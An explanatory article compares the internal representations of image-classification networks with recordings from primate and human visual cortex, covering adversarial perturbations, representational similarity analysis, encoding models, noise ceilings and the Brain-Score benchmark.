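# Do image-classification networks see as people do? Shared representations, adversarial images and the assignment of labels

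## What is being compared when a network and a person look at the same picture?

An image-classification network is a computer program that takes a photograph and outputs the name of a category, such as "golden retriever" or "garbage truck". Engineers start with a large collection of photographs that people have labelled, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until its output matches the human label on most of the photographs, so nobody has to write rules for telling a retriever from a truck. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) described AlexNet, whose approach much of the later work followed. AlexNet had about 60 million weights and was trained on more than a million photographs from 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection.

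Neuroscientists wanted a working model of how primates recognise objects, and they found that activity inside image-classification networks predicts activity in the brain areas that do this job. Researchers in machine learning and computer security found that a change to a photograph too small for a person to notice can make the same kind of network give an absurd label. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) brings together the research that measures how closely these networks resemble biological vision and the research that keeps finding images on which they clearly differ from it.

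*Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* (2023) used a network trained to name objects to predict recordings that other researchers had made with electrodes in the visual cortex of macaques. For each electrode, the study fitted a weighted sum of the network's activity to the recorded responses to a set of pictures, then tested the fit on pictures that had been held back. The later half of the network's layers gave better predictions than the earlier half for inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last of the brain areas that support object recognition. At the best layer, the typical correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.88 after a correction for noise in the recordings, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

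The other half of the puzzle comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, published ten years earlier. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly and computed a small adjustment to the pixels of each one. The paper displays examples picked at random, and AlexNet labelled every one of them "ostrich, Struthio camelus" after the adjustment. The average change, over 64 photographs, was 0.0065 on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. A person who compares the two versions sees the same object in both. Such a change is usually called an adversarial perturbation.

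The monkey recordings and the ostrich misclassifications involve different networks. But the networks belong to the same family, and Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could find such perturbations for every image they tried on every network they studied. To understand how one kind of system can match the brain so well and fail so strangely, it helps to know exactly what the researchers measured in each case, and at what stage between the input image and the label.

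### From pixels to a label

A network given a photograph of a golden retriever on a lawn receives a list of numbers. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers.

The first layer of a convolutional network, such as AlexNet, slides many small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. At each position the program multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. In most networks it then sets negative sums to zero. The result is large where the patch of picture fits the filter, for instance where a dark region meets a light one at a certain angle. The next layer applies its own filters to these results, so its units can respond to combinations of edges, and later layers build on earlier ones in the same way. AlexNet has five such layers. Some are followed by a pooling step,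 which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so the exact position of a feature matters less in later layers. Vision transformers, a later design, combine information from different parts of the picture differently, but they also turn pixels into scores through a series of layers.

An image's representation in a layer is the pattern of activity it produces there. One photograph therefore has many representations, and people who speak of "the" representation usually mean a late one, often the last before the scores. Szegedy and colleagues write *φ(x)* for a layer's activity when the image is *x*. They also give a reason to treat the pattern as a whole rather than unit by unit. Images that strongly excite one unit tend to have something in common, but so do images that strongly excite a random mixture of units, which suggests that individual units are no more meaningful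 than mixtures of them.

A representation is still not a name. The rule that turns one into the other is the readout, and in most classifiers it is about as simple as a rule can be. Each category *c* has its own list of weights *w(c)*, one for every unit in the final representation, and a constant *b(c)*. The program multiplies, adds up and gets a score:

score(*c*) = *w(c)* · *φ(x)* + *b(c)*

The system labels the image with the name of the highest-scoring category. Many networks also convert the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax, which raises the number *e* to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. If a toy network with three categories scores the retriever photograph 4.0 for "golden retriever", 3.5 for "lion" and 0 for "garbage truck", softmax gives probabilities of about 62%, 37% and 1%. If a change to the picture then raises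 the lion score to 4.1 and leaves the others alone, the probabilities become roughly 47%, 52% and 1%, and this small change in one score switches the label from "golden retriever" to "lion".

The two versions of the picture lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary, the surface where the assigned label changes. With a linear readout, the boundary between "golden retriever" and "lion" is flat in the space of final representations, because it consists of the points where two weighted sums are equal. In the space of images, the same boundary can be intricately bent and folded because of how the earlier layers transform the pixels. No formula describes its shape in terms that a person could check against a photograph, so researchers learn about it by altering an image and seeing when the label changes.

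An ordinary classifier assigns every image a label from a fixed list, even if the image is television static, unless its makers add a way to answer "nothing in particular". Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that training teaches a classifier to tell one class of objects from another, not to tell objects from meaningless patterns. They reasonably conclude that a confident label on an unrecognisable image does reveal a difference from human judgment, but that it tests where the boundaries between categories lie less directly than a disagreement about an image that people can classify.

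### From the eye to a spoken name

When a person or a monkey looks at the same photograph, light falls on the retina, and signals travel through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the brain. V1 is the first in a chain of areas that supports object recognition, followed by V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Anatomists call this chain the ventral stream because it runs along the lower side of the brain.

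Cells in V1 respond to simple features, such as an edge at a particular orientation. Cells further along the ventral stream respond to more complex patterns and tolerate more variation in their position and size. Modellers have built this progression into computer programs by hand. *Neural Tuning Size in a Model of Primate Visual Processing* (2016) uses one such model, HMAX, to study face perception. The lowest layer of HMAX represents V1 cells with a preferred orientation, and the highest represents cells in IT. The ventral stream and layered networks are therefore alike partly by design. In a network like AlexNet, unlike in HMAX, training on labelled photographs sets the weights in every layer.

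By the time activity reaches IT, it carries a good deal of information about what the object is. According to Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, the representation in IT enables primates to recognise an object from a brief glimpse, across changes of viewpoint and background. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* (2026) lists regions in macaque IT and the corresponding human cortex that respond selectively to faces, places, bodies, tools or written words, but adds that large stretches of higher visual cortex remain poorly understood. According to *Non-uniqueness Phenomenon of Object Representation in Modeling IT Cortex* (2020), how cells in IT come to respond consistently despite changes of lighting and viewpoint is also still largely an open question.

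However, IT contains no list of 1,000 names. To say "golden retriever" aloud, a person has to connect what they see with what they know about dogs, choose a word and pronounce it. The choice depends on more than vision, since the same animal can correctly be called "a dog" by a passer-by, "a golden retriever" by a breeder and "Rex" by its owner. A monkey cannot name what it sees, so experimenters train it to pick between pictures. Researchers can also fit a rule, called a readout, that computes the category from the recorded activity of IT cells. This shows that the information is present in IT, but not that the animal's brain uses the same rule, let alone that a human speaker does.

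The two chains correspond reasonably well up to the late representation, then diverge. To compare labels, researchers have to set the person and the network the same question. Reznik and colleagues asked people to choose between two category names for each image and to mark their choice as "certain", "hesitating" or "guessing". For the network, they ignored the scores for the other 998 categories and took the higher of the two remaining scores as its answer.

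### Encoding, similarity and labels

Whether a network "sees as people do" is several questions, and treating them as one causes much confusion. In *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) define representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. They leave open whether systems with similar representations also behave alike. They trace such questions back to John Locke, who wondered whether one could ever find out that two people experience the same colour differently.

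Researchers can compare how the two systems encode images by setting electrode recordings or brain scans against the activity of a network's layers. A network's units do not correspond one-to-one with neurons, so researchers need a rule for translating between them, and what counts as "alike" depends on that rule. Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) meant this kind of agreement when they described the internal representations of early deep networks, in *Brain-Score*, as remarkably similar to those in the primate brain.

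One thing to compare is which images the network and the person find similar. A person can report that a wolf looks more like a husky than like a bus. For a network, researchers usually use the distance between its representations of two images as a proxy, with a short distance counting as high similarity. This convention may fail. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that computer-vision researchers commonly treated distance between network features as an approximation to perceived difference. They called the approximation flawed if images that people cannot tell apart belong to completely different classes in the network's representation.

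The third question is whether they assign the same labels. It concerns only the final step, naming, and can have a different answer from the other two. A colour-blind driver calls the top light "red" and the bottom one "green" as reliably as everyone else by going on position, so the labels agree even though the encodings differ. Two people can also agree closely about which vessels on a shelf look alike and still disagree about which are cups and which are mugs.

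The two results in the opening example therefore don't contradict each other. The recordings concern how monkeys encode pictures that nobody had altered to mislead the network. The ostrich result concerns how the network's labels differ from people's on images that an optimisation procedure had built to produce an error. Going from monkey cells to human judgments requires a further inference, though a common one. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, take IT to serve object recognition in both species and use data from both. The change of label also doesn't show how far the perturbation moved the final representation, because the output would be "ostrich" whether the representation moved a long way or only slightly, across a boundary that was already close.

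The kind of agreement that matters depends on how the network is used. Someone who relies on a network to sort pictures needs it to give the same labels as people on the images it will receive, including any that somebody has tampered with. Predicting IT activity well does not show that it will. Researchers who search a network's layers for human concepts, such as a pattern of activity that stands for "dog", are counting on it to encode images as people do. Correct labels on ordinary photographs are weak evidence for this, because a network, like the colour-blind driver, can get the right label in a different way.

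## How is a network's encoding of images compared with a brain's?

Researchers show the same images to a network and to an animal or a person, record both sets of responses, and calculate how well they agree. The network's responses are easier to record, since a program can print the activity of every unit in every layer without any noise. Every method of recording brain activity picks up only a small sample or a blurred version of it, and the comparison covers only what the method picks up.

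### What the recordings contain

Electrodes come closest to measuring single cells. Schrimpf and colleagues used macaque recordings for the first version of Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their resemblance to the primate visual system. Two monkeys, each with three implanted electrode arrays, viewed 2,560 grey-scale pictures of objects pasted onto natural backgrounds. The arrays recorded activity at 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT. The monkeys saw each picture about 50 times, for a tenth of a second each time, and the researchers averaged the firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after it appeared.

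A site's "response" to a picture is therefore a single number, which leaves out how the firing changed within that tenth of a second and how it varied between showings. The 168 sites are also a tiny sample of the millions of cells in IT.

Researchers mostly record human brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which needs no surgery and covers whole areas of cortex. It measures changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve activity by several seconds. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, used scans of 24 people, taken every 2.18 seconds, that divided the brain into cubes 2 millimetres wide, called voxels. Each voxel contains hundreds of thousands of cells, so if neighbouring cells respond to different things, the scan mostly shows their average. A new picture appeared every three seconds, before the blood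 response to the previous one had faded, so the researchers used regression to estimate how much of the signal came from each picture.

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) has the opposite strengths. Sensors around the head measure the weak magnetic fields produced when many thousands of cells are active together. They track this activity millisecond by millisecond, but each sensor mixes signals from a wide stretch of cortex. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages with electrodes on the scalp and mixes signals in a similar way.

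All of these methods produce a table with one row per image, and so does the network. The rows of the two tables match, but the columns don't, because the brain's are electrodes, voxels or sensors and the network's are units. Researchers can either avoid matching the columns, by comparing the distances between images in one table with those in the other, or fit a rule that translates one set of columns into the other.

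### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances between responses to a set of images. It characterises a representation by the table of these distances (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*). An invented example with four images, two electrodes and two network units can show every step.

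| Image | Electrode 1 | Electrode 2 | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wolf | 7 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Bus | 1 | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| Truck | 1 | 11 | 6 | 0 |

The electrodes' responses to the retriever and the wolf differ by 3 and by 4, so the distance between the two images in the brain is √(3² + 4²) = 5. In the network it is √(2² + 0²) = 2. Four images make six pairs, and the same calculation for each pair gives two lists of six distances, one for the brain and one for the network. Within each list, the pairs are ranked from closest (1) to most distant (6).

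| Pair | Brain distance | Brain rank | Network distance | Network rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever and wolf | 5.0 | 2 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Retriever and bus | 15.0 | 6 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Retriever and truck | 12.7 | 5 | 6.0 | 6 |
| Wolf and bus | 10.0 | 4 | 4.2 | 4 |
| Wolf and truck | 7.8 | 3 | 4.0 | 3 |
| Bus and truck | 3.0 | 1 | 3.2 | 2 |

The last step is to correlate the two lists. Many researchers use Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the ranks. If *d* is the difference between a pair's two ranks and *n* is the number of pairs, then

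ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The two systems' ranks differ by one for four pairs and match for the other two, so Σ*d*² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89. Both systems place the animals close together and the vehicles close together, and they differ slightly on the other pairs.

Storrs and colleagues did the same with 62 images, which make 1,891 pairs. Noise makes two patterns look different even when the true responses are identical, so they calculated each distance from two independent sets of scans, whose noise was not systematically related.

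RSA can compare kinds of measurement whose individual variables don't correspond. According to the review *Representational maps in the brain*, an influential early application compared fMRI in people with recordings from single cells in monkeys. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* used RSA to relate fMRI regions, individual moments in an EEG recording and layers of a network by comparing the distances between the same 24 objects in each.

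RSA ignores some differences between encodings. Each image can be represented as a point in a space with one axis for each unit. Rotating all the points together changes the units' activity but not the distances between points, so it doesn't affect the score. Doubling all the activity doubles every distance, which doesn't affect the score either. The Spearman version depends only on the order of the distances, as *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) points out, so it also misses any distortion that preserves that order.

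However, RSA is sensitive to how much of each feature a system has. Storrs and colleagues give the example of two models that both detect edges at every orientation. One has about the same number of units for each orientation, while the other has most of its units for a single orientation. The models contain the same features but produce different distances. Extra features also change the distances, unless they respond identically to all the images.

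A score of 1 on the Spearman version would show that the two systems rank the pairs of tested images in the same order, from most alike to most different, but not that any unit behaves like any neuron or that the agreement extends to other images.

### Encoding models

The correlation of 0.88 for macaque IT came from an encoding model, a regression that predicts recordings from a network's activity. For one electrode, Schrimpf and colleagues write

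*y* = *Xw* + *ε*

where *y* is the list of responses to the images, *X* is the network's table of activity, *w* is a list of weights, one per unit, and *ε* is noise. The score is the correlation between predictions and recordings on images left out of the fit.

The example above shows why the left-out images matter. A fit to electrode 1 on the retriever, the wolf and the bus, with a constant added, gives

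response = 10 − 1.5 × (unit 1) − 0.5 × (unit 2)

The formula reproduces all three responses exactly, but three adjustable numbers can match almost any three responses, so the real test is the truck. The formula predicts a response of 1 to the truck, which matches the recording. For electrode 2, the same procedure fits the first three images exactly but predicts 14 for the truck, when the recorded response was 11.

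In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved a limit on any measure whose score stays the same however the units are stretched and mixed, provided that no information is lost. Such a measure gives the same score to every layer that has at least as many units as there are images, if no image's response is a weighted sum of the others. Network layers often have far more units than an experiment has images, so researchers would learn very little from a regression without safeguards.

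One safeguard is to penalise large weights. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

‖*y* − *Xw*‖² + *λ*‖*w*‖²

The first term is the total squared error on the training images, and the second grows with the size of the weights. A larger *λ* keeps the weights smaller. Schrimpf and colleagues limited their fit differently, by reducing each layer to the 1,000 combinations of units that varied most across a separate set of photographs. They then used partial least squares, a form of regression, restricted to 25 combinations of those 1,000. The score for a brain area was the median over its recording sites, averaged over several divisions of the images into training and test sets.

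According to BERG, a toolkit that simulates brain responses with networks from Brain-Score, whoever submits a network to the ranking also specifies the layer that best predicts each brain area. Choosing layers this way adds a little fitting and gives a network with many layers more chances to do well.

A more complicated rule would often predict better than a weighted sum. Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, give the usual reason for using a weighted sum anyway, which is the assumption that later brain areas apply roughly linear functions to their inputs. Also, a powerful enough rule could do the visual processing itself, and the score would then reflect the rule more than the network. Kazemian (2025), in the Stanford lecture *Model-Brain Mapping Methods*, recommends nonlinear rules for engineering, where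 accurate prediction is the goal, but not for testing theories of the brain.

The regression weights can undo a rotation of the network's representation, amplify weak features, shrink strong ones, and ignore features that the brain area lacks. Such differences therefore have little effect on the score, although the penalty in ridge regression makes very weak features harder to use. A perfect score would show that weighted sums of the network's activity can reproduce the recorded responses to the test images. The brain area might still lack some of what the network represents, which researchers can examine by predicting the network's activity from the brain's responses.

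### The noise ceiling

A monkey responds to the same picture a little differently each time, and no model can predict the random part of its response. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the score a perfect model would reach despite this randomness.

For electrode recordings, researchers usually split the repeated showings of each picture into two halves and correlate the average responses. If the correlation between the halves is *r*, a standard formula estimates the reliability of the full average, which has less noise, as 2*r*/(1 + *r*). Halves that correlate at 0.6 imply a reliability of 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. Schrimpf and colleagues give this correction for their behavioural data:

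corrected score = raw correlation / √(reliability of the network × reliability of the data)

An ordinary network gives the same output every time, so its reliability is 1. If the data have a reliability of 0.75, a perfect model would reach a raw correlation of √0.75, or about 0.87. A model with a raw correlation of 0.52 would then get a corrected score of 0.60.

Storrs and colleagues used differences between people instead. They correlated each person's table of distances with the average of other people's tables for a lower limit, and with an average that included that person for an upper limit. The ceiling was low, with an average squared correlation of only 0.16, so one person's table typically correlated at about 0.4 with the group's. Three of the nine networks in the study were statistically indistinguishable from the lower limit. The researchers concluded that these images and scans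 revealed no clear discrepancy, not that better models were impossible.

Corrected scores can also be reported with or without squaring the correlations, and the two forms are easy to confuse. The best versions of the networks in that study explained on average 48% of the explainable variance, which is a ratio of squared correlations. Without the squaring, the same result would be about 0.69, which readers would probably find more impressive.

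It isn't obvious how to set the ceiling for a network's score. Showing one animal the same images repeatedly measures how reliable the recordings are, while comparing individuals also counts real differences between their brains. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) argues for the second approach, in which a network should differ from a brain by no more than one brain differs from another. This is reasonable for a model of the species, but a network can pass without capturing the particular features of any individual's brain.

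### Kernel alignment and unit matching

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a close relative of RSA. It compares tables of similarities between images instead of distances, and it needs no fitting. If *X* and *Y* are the two tables of activity, with the average of each column subtracted, the linear version that Kornblith and colleagues recommend is

CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The top line is large when units in one system vary together with units in the other, and the bottom line removes the effect of overall scale. Like RSA, CKA ignores rotation and overall rescaling but responds to reweighted or extra features. A score of 1 would mean that the two clouds of points have the same shape, apart from size and orientation, on the images tested.

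For the four images above, CKA is 0.96 and RSA is 0.89. The two measures usually agree, but they are not interchangeable. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) calculated both on the same fMRI data and found that their scores correlated at 0.91 across brain regions. CKA gave relatively higher scores to an object-selective region and lower ones to early visual areas, because it gives more weight to the few directions in which responses vary most.

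Unit matching is stricter because it compares individual units with individual neurons. In the simplest version that Kazemian describes, each neuron is paired with the unit whose activity correlates best with it across the images. A variant called soft matching can divide a neuron's match among several units, using the division that minimizes the total mismatch. The mismatch between a unit and a neuron is 1 minus their correlation. By this measure, neither unit in the example matches electrode 1 well, because the electrode's response tends to fall as either unit's activity rises. The encoding model could account for this relationship with negative weights.

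Rotation lowers a one-to-one matching score because it mixes the units together. A perfect score would mean that every recorded neuron has a counterpart in the network with the same pattern of responses to the tested images. The neuron and its counterpart could still arrive at those responses by different steps.

| Measure | Rotation | Overall rescaling | Reweighted features | Extra features in the network |
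|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, linear CKA | No effect | No effect | Changes the score | Changes the score |
| Encoding model | No effect | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| One-to-one matching | Changes the score | No effect | No effect if it only rescales single units | No effect on neurons already matched |
| Soft matching | Changes the score | No effect | No effect if it only rescales single units | Changes the score |

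Researchers disagree about whether rotation should count as a difference between representations. Marvi and colleagues point out that parts of visual cortex consistently favour particular categories, such as faces or food, and that a measure that ignores rotation cannot detect this. In their simulations, RSA gave rotated copies of a representation high similarity scores with the original, while a measure they designed to track such preferences gave lower scores as the rotation grew. Kazemian, however, notes that most brain areas, including IT, do not have exactly the same units in different individuals. A test is too strict for a network if one monkey fails it when compared with another.

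*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) offers a sensible way to choose, from data, what kind of mapping to allow between a network's responses and a brain's. Researchers first find the narrowest kind that can translate one animal's responses into another's, then use only that kind to compare the network with the brain.

### What a flexible fit does to the scores

Storrs and colleagues measured the effect of fitting by comparing nine networks, from the 8-layer AlexNet to one with 201 layers, with human IT in two ways. In one version, the features within each layer kept the proportions that training had given them. In the other, the researchers reduced each layer to 100 combined features and weighted these to match the brain's distances as closely as possible. In both versions, they also chose how much each layer should count. They always tested the result on people and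 images not used in the fitting.

The reweighting raised the share of explainable variance that the trained networks explained from about 20% to 48% on average. For untrained networks with random weights, it raised the share from 12% to 21%. Fitting an untrained network to the brain therefore raised its score about as much as training it on more than a million photographs.

The reweighting also shrank the differences between networks. Before it, 8 of the 36 pairs of networks differed by more than the normal variation between people, and afterwards none did. The same nine networks also matched V1 well when the researchers fitted them to V1 instead, although the distances in V1 are quite unlike those in IT.

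The higher scores are real, because they held up on new people and new images. Storrs and colleagues conclude that training gives networks many of the right features in the wrong proportions. But a high score after fitting reflects both the network and the fitting, and if nine different designs all reach it, the score gives little reason to prefer one of them as a model of the brain. The unfitted scores are a better test of whether learning to name objects is enough to produce the brain's geometry.

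Limiting the fit can reveal differences between networks. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) notes that networks with the same design and training images tend to predict the brain about equally well, but may capture different aspects of its responses. The study therefore limited the regression to a few units at a time. For V2, the networks differed mainly in how much the few most predictive units contributed, while each additional unit improved prediction by about the same amount in every network.

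### How Brain-Score combines the tests

The result of any single test depends on the images, animals and fitting choices used, so Brain-Score averages many tests. In the 2018 version, a network's overall score was the mean of three numbers: its encoding-model scores for V4 and IT, and a behavioural score. For the behavioural score, 1,472 people saw images for a tenth of a second and chose which of two objects each one contained. A network scored well if its accuracy on each image, with each wrong alternative, was similar to people's, so a network that made no mistakes would not get full marks.

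By 2024 the platform had grown to 51 tests, according to *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024). The neural tests covered V1, V2, V4 and IT, and the overall score was the mean of the neural and behavioural scores. Brain-Score's documentation, *Benchmarks*, defines each test's score as normalised by the noise ceiling, so a score of 1 means a match at ceiling level.

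The overall score is a plain mean, and because behavioural scores varied much more between networks than neural scores did, they largely decided the order. Ahlert and colleagues calculated that behaviour accounted for 95% of the variance in overall scores and neural prediction for 33% (the shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%). The two networks at the top of the ranking came 71st and 75th on the neural tests alone. When the researchers averaged each network's rank on the tests instead of its score, the new order correlated at only 0.47 with the official one. A network's scores for the separate visual areas are therefore a better guide to how closely its encoding resembles the brain's than its overall position, which could owe more to the way it makes mistakes.

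## What have recordings from visual cortex shown?

Neuroscientists had models of the ventral stream long before deep learning, but these explained its early areas better than they explained inferior temporal cortex (IT). Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte found, for example, that HMAX explained human early visual cortex well but did not group objects by category as IT does. In 2014, their study and two others, whose teams shared several members, reported that networks trained to name objects matched IT much better.

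### Three studies from 2014

Yamins, Hong and colleagues built their network through an automatic search, which combined convolutional networks of different designs and was guided by how well they recognised objects. Even so, Cadieu and colleagues describe the network as predicting responses in V4 and IT and closely matching the distances between images in the ventral stream. According to Storrs and colleagues, Yamins and colleagues also showed that, among fairly shallow networks, the more accurate ones tended to predict macaque IT better. This gave neuroscientists reason to hope that progress in computer vision would bring better models of the brain.

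Cadieu and colleagues asked whether any network's representation was as useful for recognising objects as the one in IT. They made 1,960 pictures by placing computer models of 49 objects (animals, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables) on unrelated backgrounds. The objects appeared at random positions and angles, and their sizes varied by a factor of four. This variation mattered because even simple vision models can recognise objects that always look much the same. Two macaques viewed the pictures while electrodes recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4.

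AlexNet's last representation before the scores has 4,096 noise-free units, while the IT recordings came from 168 noisy sites, so a direct comparison would have favored the network. The researchers matched the networks to the recordings in number of features and amount of noise. They then fitted rules of increasing complexity that computed an object's category from each representation. If a simple rule succeeds, earlier processing must already have removed most of the effects of position, size and background.

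Models of V1 and V2 performed near chance, and HMAX did only slightly better. AlexNet, the network by Yamins and colleagues and a third network did far better, and the latest networks matched the IT recordings. Two systems could support categorisation equally well with quite different encodings, so the researchers also fitted encoding models and used RSA. The models that supported categorisation well also did well on these tests. Cadieu and colleagues left open whether the networks and the brain use similar mechanisms.

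Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte focused on representational geometry. They used fMRI data from people viewing 96 colour pictures of isolated objects, and cell recordings from monkeys viewing 92 of the same pictures. They compared these data with 37 model representations, including seven layers of AlexNet.

In both species, IT separates animate from inanimate things, and among the animate ones it groups human and animal faces together even when they look very different. None of the models trained without labels reproduced the face cluster or the clear division between animate and inanimate things. AlexNet captured the categories better and matched IT best, but each of its layers was less categorical than IT.

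That may seem odd for a network trained only to name categories. A likely reason is that its training labels didn't indicate which categories belong together. Mistaking a golden retriever for a wolf was treated as just as wrong as mistaking it for a garbage truck.

The researchers then used separate images to find the combinations of AlexNet's features that best distinguished animate from inanimate things, faces from everything else, and bodies from everything else. Together, these three combinations reached the noise ceiling for human IT, and a weighted mixture of them with AlexNet's layers did even better. The same procedure failed with the features of 27 weaker models. AlexNet's features therefore contained the information needed to reproduce IT's geometry on these images, but training had not given that information the right weight.

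Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte concluded that a model might need intensive training on labelled images to represent objects as IT does. But besides being trained with labels, AlexNet was deeper than most of the other models and had learned from 1.2 million images, while the two other models that used labels had learned from only 884. The study couldn't show which of these differences mattered.

### Successive layers and successive areas

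AlexNet's match to human IT improved from layer to layer, and its sixth and seventh layers came close to the noise ceiling. *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics* (2016) found a similar order across a larger part of the visual system. It used fMRI to compare layers with brain areas and MEG to compare them with the timing of the brain's response. Successive layers corresponded to higher visual areas and later moments in the response. An untrained network also resembled the brain to some extent, but the order emerged only after training on real-world categories.

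In the data of Storrs and colleagues, later layers matched later brain areas only after the researchers reweighted each layer's features to fit each area. Before reweighting, the layer that best matched human IT, the later area, was on average 56% of the way from input to output across their nine trained networks, and the layer that best matched V1 was at 59%. After reweighting, the figures were 70% for IT and 48% for V1.

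Storrs and colleagues also found that the match to IT usually fell sharply towards the output. They suggest that late layers lose information about degrees of similarity because the training target specifies only the correct category out of 1,000, not how similar the others are to it. If they are right, training a network to label images makes its representations more like IT's in earlier layers but less like them in the final ones.

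Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, looked for the same order in DINOv3, a large vision transformer that learns from images without labels. They fitted encoding models to fMRI from eight people, who each saw 10,000 scenes, and to MEG from four people, who saw 22,500 images. Deeper layers tended to be the best predictors of brain regions further from V1. The correlation between a layer's depth and a region's distance was only 0.38, though distance in millimetres is a rough guide to a region's place in the sequence of processing. Depth was much more closely related to timing, with a correlation above 0.8 between a layer's depth and the moment when it best predicted the MEG signal.

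### Training, size and the choice of images

Pretrained networks usually differ in design, training task and training images all at once. Raugel and colleagues instead trained eight versions of DINOv3 from scratch to vary network size, amount of training and kind of training image separately.

Training had the largest measured effect. The correlation between predicted and recorded fMRI responses, averaged over voxels, rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 afterwards. The average is low partly because it includes regions far from visual cortex. The best voxel reached 0.45. The average correlation reached half its final value after about 2% of the training. Predictions for early visual areas improved first, while those for prefrontal regions, at the front of the brain, needed much more training.

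Size made a smaller difference. Four versions trained for the same time on the same 1.7 billion images gave these results:

| Weights in the network | Average correlation with fMRI |
|---|---|
| 21 million | 0.096 |
| 86 million | 0.101 |
| 300 million | 0.105 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

The largest of the four networks has about 50 times as many weights as the smallest, but its score is only 11% higher. The improvement was greater in prefrontal regions than in V1 and V2. The 0.09 reported for training is lower than any score in the table, though it came from a version with 7 billion weights. The two analyses may not be comparable, but the figures don't show that the gains continue beyond 1.1 billion weights.

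To test the effect of the images, the researchers trained the 300-million-weight version on 10 million everyday photographs, 10 million satellite images or 10 million microscope images of cells. The kind of image affected the brain scores, and the highest scores came from the largest networks trained on the largest number of everyday photographs.

Even among ordinary photographs, the choice of training images can affect how well a network models visual cortex. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2021), in *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models*, pointed out that the collections normally used for training were designed as engineering challenges. ImageNet, for instance, has many separate categories for breeds of dog. They assembled 1.5 million images from 565 everyday categories, which they chose using word frequencies and people's ratings of how concrete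 the words were. Networks trained on this collection, called ecoset, were better models of higher visual cortex in people.

In 2014, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte concluded that labels might be necessary. DINOv3 learned without any, yet its activity predicted responses throughout the visual pathway, which shows that a network can learn many of the relevant features from images alone. This doesn't fully settle the matter, because an encoding model can amplify features that are weak in the network. The 2014 study used a harder test by asking whether the categories stood out in the unfitted distances.

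Researchers can also compare networks with brains by testing whether both change in the same way when they learn. Infobae's *Cómo cambia el cerebro cuando aprende a reconocer objetos nuevos* (2026) describes an experiment by Lynn Sörensen, James DiCarlo and Kohitij Kar. They recorded from IT in animals that had learned to recognise certain objects, such as elephants and chairs, and in animals that had not. The overall pattern of activity was very similar in both groups, with small but consistent differences.

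The researchers then trained several networks on the same objects. Only some improved as the animals did, and in those networks the layers corresponding to IT changed much as the animals' IT had. The networks also led the researchers to find that IT carried more information about an object's position after training, an effect that would have been hard to guess. This kind of test can distinguish networks that score similarly on a fixed set of recordings.

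### Does better recognition bring a better match?

Yamins and colleagues found that more accurate networks predicted IT better, but Schrimpf and colleagues reported in 2018 that among deeper and more accurate networks, further gains in accuracy did not improve the predictions. Storrs and colleagues likewise found no significant relationship between accuracy and the match to human IT across nine networks, either before fitting (a correlation of −0.38) or after it (0.32). The networks' error rates on ImageNet ranged from 20.9% to 4.9%, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five. With only nine networks, the comparison could easily have missed a real relationship of moderate strength.

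A network's depth was also a poor predictor of its match to IT, with a correlation close to zero before fitting and only 0.20 after it. MobileNet, a network designed to be small, had the best match after training and fitting. It has 3.5 million weights, compared with 138 million in the largest network tested.

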